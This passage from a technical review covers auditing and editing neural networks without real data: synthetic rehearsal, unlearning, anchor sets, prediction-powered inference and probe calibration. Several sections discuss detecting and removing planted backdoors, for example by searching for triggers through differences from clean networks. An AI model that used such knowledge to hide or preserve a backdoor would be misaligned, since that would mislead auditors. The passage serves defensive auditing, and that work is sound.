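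This success depended on real data, because the examples the model imitated came from a 1% sample of the training sets. The researchers therefore determined which tasks it rehearsed and provided examples of them. They also tested the model on those same tasks. Huang and colleagues note that people could write the examples by hand, but they would still have to know which tasks to include. Keeping only examples near the cluster centres also favours typical cases over unusual ones.

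There is some evidence that synthesized inputs can also protect a model's general abilities. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alpaca-7b, a model trained to follow general instructions, and rehearsed synthesized examples resembling its original instruction data. The model's scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following were similar to or better than its scores with real rehearsal data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses a similar approach for models whose instruction data has not been released, reconstructing a general-purpose set from the base model and mixing it with the new material.

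### Unlearning without the retained data

Some unlearning methods estimate the effect on the retained data without synthesizing any inputs. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, studied an editor who has a trained classifier and the examples to forget, but nothing else. For a simple linear classifier with weights $w$, a known formula removes the influence of the forget set in one step (apart from a little random noise, which hides remaining traces):

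$$w_{\text{new}} = w + H_r^{-1}\,\nabla_f$$

$\nabla_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. $H_r$, the Hessian of the loss on the retained data, measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move in each direction. It serves the same purpose as $C$ in ROME, and for a linear classifier with a squared loss it is nearly the same matrix.

Ahmed and colleagues estimate $H_r$ by applying hundreds of small random perturbations to the weights and recording how the loss on the forget set changes. They assume that the loss on the retained data would change by a similar amount. The following table compares the result with retraining on the real retained data, for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10.

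| Share of data forgotten | Retrained: accuracy on retained data | Estimated $H_r$: accuracy on retained data |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 74% | 71% |
| 15% | 75% | 60% |

Increasing the random movements from 500 to 1,000 closed the three-point gap at 10%. An editor without retained data would not see that gap and so might not know that 500 was too few.

The forget sets in these tests were random samples of the training data, so they resembled the retained data, which makes the central assumption fairly safe. A request to forget one patient's scans or everything about one subject would produce a forget set unlike the retained data. The estimate could then be far off in directions that only the retained data use.

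Generated images can also replace the retained data when the network being edited is itself an image generator. Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, start from the fact that the original training distribution $p^*$ is a mixture of the forget set $p_F$ and the retained data $p_R$:

$$p^* = \pi\, p_F + (1-\pi)\, p_R$$

They train a new generator so that its images, mixed with the forget set, match what the original generator learned. The forget set makes up a share $\pi$ of the mixture, so the new generator must supply the rest.

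On CIFAR-10, they removed automobiles and trucks from two kinds of generator. For comparison, they trained generators from scratch on real images of the other eight classes. They measured quality by FID (lower is better) against those real images.

| Type of generator | FID without retained data | FID with real retained data | Images still showing automobiles / trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 3.15 | 2.82 | 1.11% / 1.25% |
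| Flow matching | 5.81 | 5.12 | 0.56% / 0.39% |

The loss of quality is small, but Leonov and colleagues used real retained images to choose the share of forget images in the mixture. In theory this share should be 0.2, since they removed two classes out of ten. That worked best for the score-based generator, but the flow-matching generator still produced about 3% automobiles and 3% trucks at 0.2, so they chose 0.6 for it. A share of 0.9 raised the score-based generator's FID to 10.36 and brought both removed classes back to roughly their original frequency.

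Leonov and colleagues suggest that editors who have no retained images start near the theoretical share. If direct evaluation is critical, they suggest selecting suitable test images from the original generator's output. Such a test would detect a general loss of quality, but probably not the loss of something the original generator rarely produced.

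## How can an auditor detect and reduce the skew?

If an auditor can get real inputs, they provide a better check than a test made from the network's own output, and a few are often enough.

### An anchor set of real inputs

An anchor set is a small sample of real inputs for checking results obtained on synthesized ones. Take the invented network with a true accuracy of 76% and a synthesized score of 90%. An auditor collects $n = 200$ real inputs at random, has experts label them, and finds that the network gets 152 right. The usual 95% interval is

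$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.76 \pm 0.059$$

or about 70% to 82%, which rules out the synthesized score. Another sample of 200 would give a slightly different count, but only about one in a thousand would produce an interval that includes 90%. Smaller errors are harder to catch. In about a third of samples, the interval would still include 83%, the estimate from rescaling the visible kinds of input. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many inputs.

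The anchor set also reveals regions that the probes miss. The unusual inputs in that example make up 10% of real use but none of the probes. About 20 of the 200 anchor inputs would be unusual, and the network would get about two of them right. Twenty inputs are too few to estimate accuracy precisely (the interval runs from about 3% to 30%), but they show that the network mostly fails in a region the probes missed.

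All this requires a random sample of real use. An auditor may learn little about one hospital from two hundred scans taken at another. The auditor also has to keep the anchor set out of the synthesis. If they adjust the method until its score matches the anchor score, the match is no longer independent evidence.

Rare behaviours are the main weakness. If a behaviour occurs on one real input in 1,000, the chance that 200 inputs all miss it is

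$$(1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 0.82$$

An auditor needs about 3,000 ordinary inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on one input in 1,000, and a planted trigger might never appear in ordinary inputs. An auditor therefore still needs synthesis to search for rare behaviours, even with a good anchor set.

### Stretching a small number of labels

Expert labels often cost more than the inputs. If the auditor has many real inputs but few labels, an automatic grader can score the rest. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use a small human-labelled set to measure the bias of AI-written labels and then correct for it. Their main tool is prediction-powered inference, for which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives an estimator that we can write as

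$$\hat{A} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g(x'_j) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big[s(x_i) - \lambda\, g(x_i)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the experts' score, $g$ is the grader's score, $L$ is the number of labelled inputs and $U$ the number of unlabelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased, because the grader's average error cancels between the two terms.

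Suppose the grader accepts 90% of the network's answers on 10,000 unlabelled real inputs. On the 200 labelled inputs, it also accepts 90%, but the experts accept 76%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 90% minus this 14-point gap, or 76%. If the grader's only error is accepting some wrong answers, the interval narrows from ±5.9 to ±4.8 points, about what 300 expert labels alone would give.

The cancellation works only if both sets of inputs come from the same distribution. If the 10,000 inputs are synthesized, the first term averages over $Q$ and the second over $P$, which leaves an error of

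$$\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[g] - \mathbb{E}_P[g]\big)$$

Even a perfect grader doesn't help, because with $\lambda = 1$ its correction would be zero and the formula would return the synthesized score of 90%, with an interval of only ±0.6 points around the wrong number. So this method can repair circular labels, but not wrong proportions or missing regions. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the error by ignoring the synthesized inputs.

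*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) tests synthetic data on text-analysis tasks, such as studying politeness and political stance. Estimates from synthetic data alone were largely biased, but combining it with human labels sometimes increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates the grader's true and false positive rates on a small labelled sample and builds them into a statistical test. Those rates may not hold for synthesized text that looks unlike the labelled sample.

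### Synthesis across several networks

An auditor without real inputs may still have access to other networks. Synthesized inputs that work on several networks should depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* applies this idea to metamers. The search adjusts an image for ten steps to match a photograph's activations in one network, then switches to the next, and cycles through the set for 40,000 steps. Networks outside the set then classify the result. On average, they recognized 42% of the metamers from late layers. In earlier experiments, the figure was usually below 20%. For metamers from middle layers, the average was 75% across 100 random sets of two to ten networks.

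The results depend on the choice of networks. Sets of convolutional networks, such as ResNets, produced recognizable metamers even from late layers, but sets of ordinary transformers did not. Sets of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that often failed on other networks, so a natural look does not guarantee that other networks will recognize an image.

An auditor can also use several networks to check images that came from only one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) made 256,000 images from a single CIFAR-100 classifier and trained new networks on them from scratch, without further help from the original. Their method, *NaturalInversion*, extends DeepInversion with a new generator for each batch and adds patterns from the classifier's feature maps to the images. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on the real photographs in the CIFAR-100 training set.

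| Source of images | New network | DeepInversion | NaturalInversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | 49.61% | 74.55% |
| ResNet-34 | VGG-11 | 39.46% | 67.31% |
| ResNet-34 | MobileNetV2 | 34.86% | 64.34% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 72.38% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-11 | 41.94% | 67.95% |
| VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | 31.32% | 62.86% |

If the images mostly encoded quirks of one architecture, a related network should learn much more from them than an unrelated one. With NaturalInversion, changing the source network changes each new network's accuracy by about two points or less. This supports Kim and colleagues' claim that their images are less biased towards the model that made them. However, the images' recall was only 29%, compared with 1% for DeepInversion, so passing this test is weak evidence of coverage, as is a good distillation result.

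Using several networks has a cost, because an audit is often about what is peculiar to one network. The ensemble method aims to disregard such peculiarities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor is searching for images of the class "frog" using a network with a backdoor and three clean ones:

| Change to the image | Rise in score, audited network | Rise in score, each clean network | Average of all four | Audited minus clean |
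|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a frog's features | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Adding the trigger | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

To find a hidden behaviour, an auditor should search for inputs that maximize the difference between networks. This search finds the backdoor's trigger, though it may also turn up harmless differences, whereas maximizing the average produces an image of a frog and misses the backdoor. The auditor should use the average to look for features that most networks share.

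Averaging also leaves in place errors that all the networks share, as do pooling self-written tests and selecting varied texts. For example, four networks trained on photographs of arms holding dumbbells would probably all generate dumbbells with arms attached.

### Probes calibrated on known networks

A probe doesn't have to resemble a real input if the auditor knows from experience what the responses to it mean. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, used thousands of small image classifiers whose accuracy they already knew. They showed each classifier $f$ the same $k$ probes and trained a predictor $C$ to estimate its accuracy from the outputs:

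$$\hat{y} = C\big(f(p_1), f(p_2), \ldots, f(p_k)\big)$$

Training adjusts the probes and the predictor together. The ProbeGen method produces all the probes with one shared generator, which gives them more structure and reduces overfitting.

Kahana and colleagues measured success with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that the predictions ordered correctly minus the share they ordered incorrectly. On a collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers with varied architectures, ProbeGen reached 0.933 with 64 probes, so it ordered about 97% of pairs correctly. ProbeGen's probes look like abstract patterns. When the researchers replaced individually optimized probes with random synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, and trained only the predictor, the results were about as good.

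Calibration thus avoids the usual problem with skew, because the predictor learns how a network's responses to strange images relate to its accuracy on real ones. Once the auditor has fitted the probes, auditing a new network takes only 64 or 128 queries and doesn't require its weights.

The implied relationship may not hold for a different kind of network. Kahana and colleagues noticed that accurate classifiers gave sharper probabilities on the probes and inaccurate ones gave more uniform ones. A predictor that used only how spread out the probabilities were still reached 0.877. The predictor might therefore rate a network too low if it was trained to give cautious probabilities, or too high if it was confidently wrong, and the auditor would not be able to tell from the output.

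Experiments with other methods show that the choice of reference networks affects accuracy. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) studies families of networks fine-tuned from the same original, and reports that adding reference networks from other families worsened predictions about a given family. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted which classes a vision model had learned from by subtracting what its family has in common from one layer's weights, then applying probes to the result. Replacing 5% of a family's reference networks with networks from other families lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and replacing 10% lowered it by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

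An auditor can identify a network's family from its weights. Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 networks from three families with the same architecture, and a standard clustering method separated the families perfectly. An auditor could therefore measure how far a new network is from each known family and refuse to give a reading if it is far from all of them. This check requires access to the weights and might not detect unusual training within a family.

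The US research programme on backdoors had similar difficulties with detectors that teams tuned on reference networks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) tested detectors from three rounds of the competition on networks from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on networks from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors worked better across rounds, after the team had seen more kinds of networks. A varied reference collection seems to help, but all these detectors were for image classifiers, and methods often failed when moved from images to language.

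Setting up calibration also takes a lot of computing, as much as training models of the kind under study, by Kahana and colleagues' estimate. All the networks must take the same kind of input, and their outputs must mean the same thing. An auditor of a medical classifier would need many comparable classifiers with known accuracy, and measuring that accuracy would require real scans. Neither Kahana and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues tested their probes on large language models.

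### Why finitely many probes can miss a behaviour

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) improved on ProbeGen by recording the activations in every layer as well as the final outputs. Its method, HiddenProbe, raised Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.898 to 0.920 for small transformers trained on handwritten digits, and from 0.885 to 0.916 for those trained on news articles. It often needed half as many probes or fewer.

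They also proved that, for a network with smooth activation functions and $q$ adjustable weights, almost any $2q + 1$ probes are enough to determine the whole function. But a model with 7 billion weights would require about 14 billion probes, with exact outputs.

For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, no finite number is enough. To see why, take a network with one input and choose an interval from $a$ to $b$ that contains no probe. With $m$ as its midpoint, three ReLU units can compute

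$$h(x) = \max(0, x-a) - 2\max(0, x-m) + \max(0, x-b)$$

This function is zero up to $a$, rises to a peak at $m$, and returns to zero at $b$. Networks that compute $h$ and $2h$ agree on every probe but differ inside the gap. Adding probes shrinks the gaps but does not remove them.

Sarangi and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks. If two networks agree on enough probes drawn at random from some distribution, they probably differ little on average over that distribution. This is useful for judging ordinary use if the probes are real inputs. The networks could still differ greatly on very rare inputs, and with synthesized probes the guarantee applies only to the synthesized distribution.

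### Unlabelled photographs from the web

For everyday subjects, an auditor can collect real photographs online, though many will be unsuitable. A search for "cat" may return cartoons and pictures of cat food. *Distribution Shift Matters for Knowledge Distillation with Webly Collected Images* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents KD3, a method for choosing useful images and distilling a teacher with them.

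KD3 combines the teacher's and student's probabilities for each image. The teacher has nearly all the weight at first, and the student has all of it from halfway through training. KD3 then keeps images whose highest combined probability exceeds a threshold for that class:

$$\text{threshold}_i = 0.95 \times \frac{n_i}{\max_j n_j}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images assigned to class $i$. If the largest class has 10,000 images and "deer" has 4,000, an image in the largest class needs a probability above 0.95, but a deer needs only 0.38. The lower threshold keeps more images from classes that would otherwise be scarce.

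The next table gives results for a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student.

| Original dataset | Student trained on original data | Best student trained on synthesized images | KD3 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 94.84% | 95.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.10% | 77.04% | 78.44% |
| CINIC | 85.09% | 80.10% | 86.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.87% | 64.01% | 66.24% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing images at random reduced the KD3 student's accuracy to 90.22%, while using only the teacher to choose them gave 94.01%, so selection helps.

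The table overstates the case for web photographs in two ways. First, Tang and colleagues used ImageNet as their web collection, which is much cleaner than search results. Tiny-ImageNet and most of CINIC also come from ImageNet, so the collection may have included some of the teacher's own training images. Second, KD3 gives the student a copy of the teacher's final layer. Without that copy, the student reached at most 93.98% on CIFAR-10 and 76.92% on CIFAR-100, slightly less than the best students trained on synthesized images.

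KD3's selection rule would also be a poor way to build a test. Suppose a network is confident about 60% of photographs and classifies 93% of those correctly, but only half of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 76%, but an auditor who kept only the confident cases would measure 93%. The photographs would be real, so the skew would come entirely from letting the network choose them. It is better to sample at random from a relevant source and have people remove irrelevant images, such as cartoons and cat food, without seeing the network's answers.

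Unlabelled photographs are most useful for questions that don't require correct answers, such as whether an edit changed the network's behaviour. They cost little, but the web is rarely a useful source of private records or medical scans, and a language model may have memorized text found there.

### Claims and the evidence they need

How much of this an auditor needs depends on the claim. For instance, to support a claim that an edit had no side effects, an auditor can run the original and edited networks on the same randomly chosen real inputs. If none of 3,000 inputs shows a meaningful change, the auditor can be 95% confident that the edit affects fewer than about 0.1% of such inputs. The claim should then state the kind of input tested and the 0.1% limit.

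Claims of complete removal are harder to support. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem, since defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. An oracle comparison can show how well a removal method works when the planted backdoor is known, but it can't show that a different network is clean.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Use of synthesized inputs |
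|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | Repeated success on new tasks, with answers checked independently of the model | Proposing tasks |
| A capability is absent | Failure on tasks from several independent authors, including specialists, and after attempts to overcome refusals and brief fine-tuning; the claim should name the inputs and methods tried | Looking for a counterexample |
| An average score | A random anchor set with independent labels, reported with its interval | Suggesting where to collect more real inputs |
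| A hidden behaviour | An input that brings it out repeatedly, and matched inputs without the suspected feature that do not; to show that somebody planted it, evidence about the training as well | Searching for the feature |
| A completed removal | Direct questions, rewordings and attacks by people or models that did not write the forget set, followed by brief fine-tuning on unrelated data | Adding rewordings and attacks |
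| No side effects | The original and edited networks compared on real inputs, including closely related facts and rare but important uses | Covering uses for which no real inputs are available |
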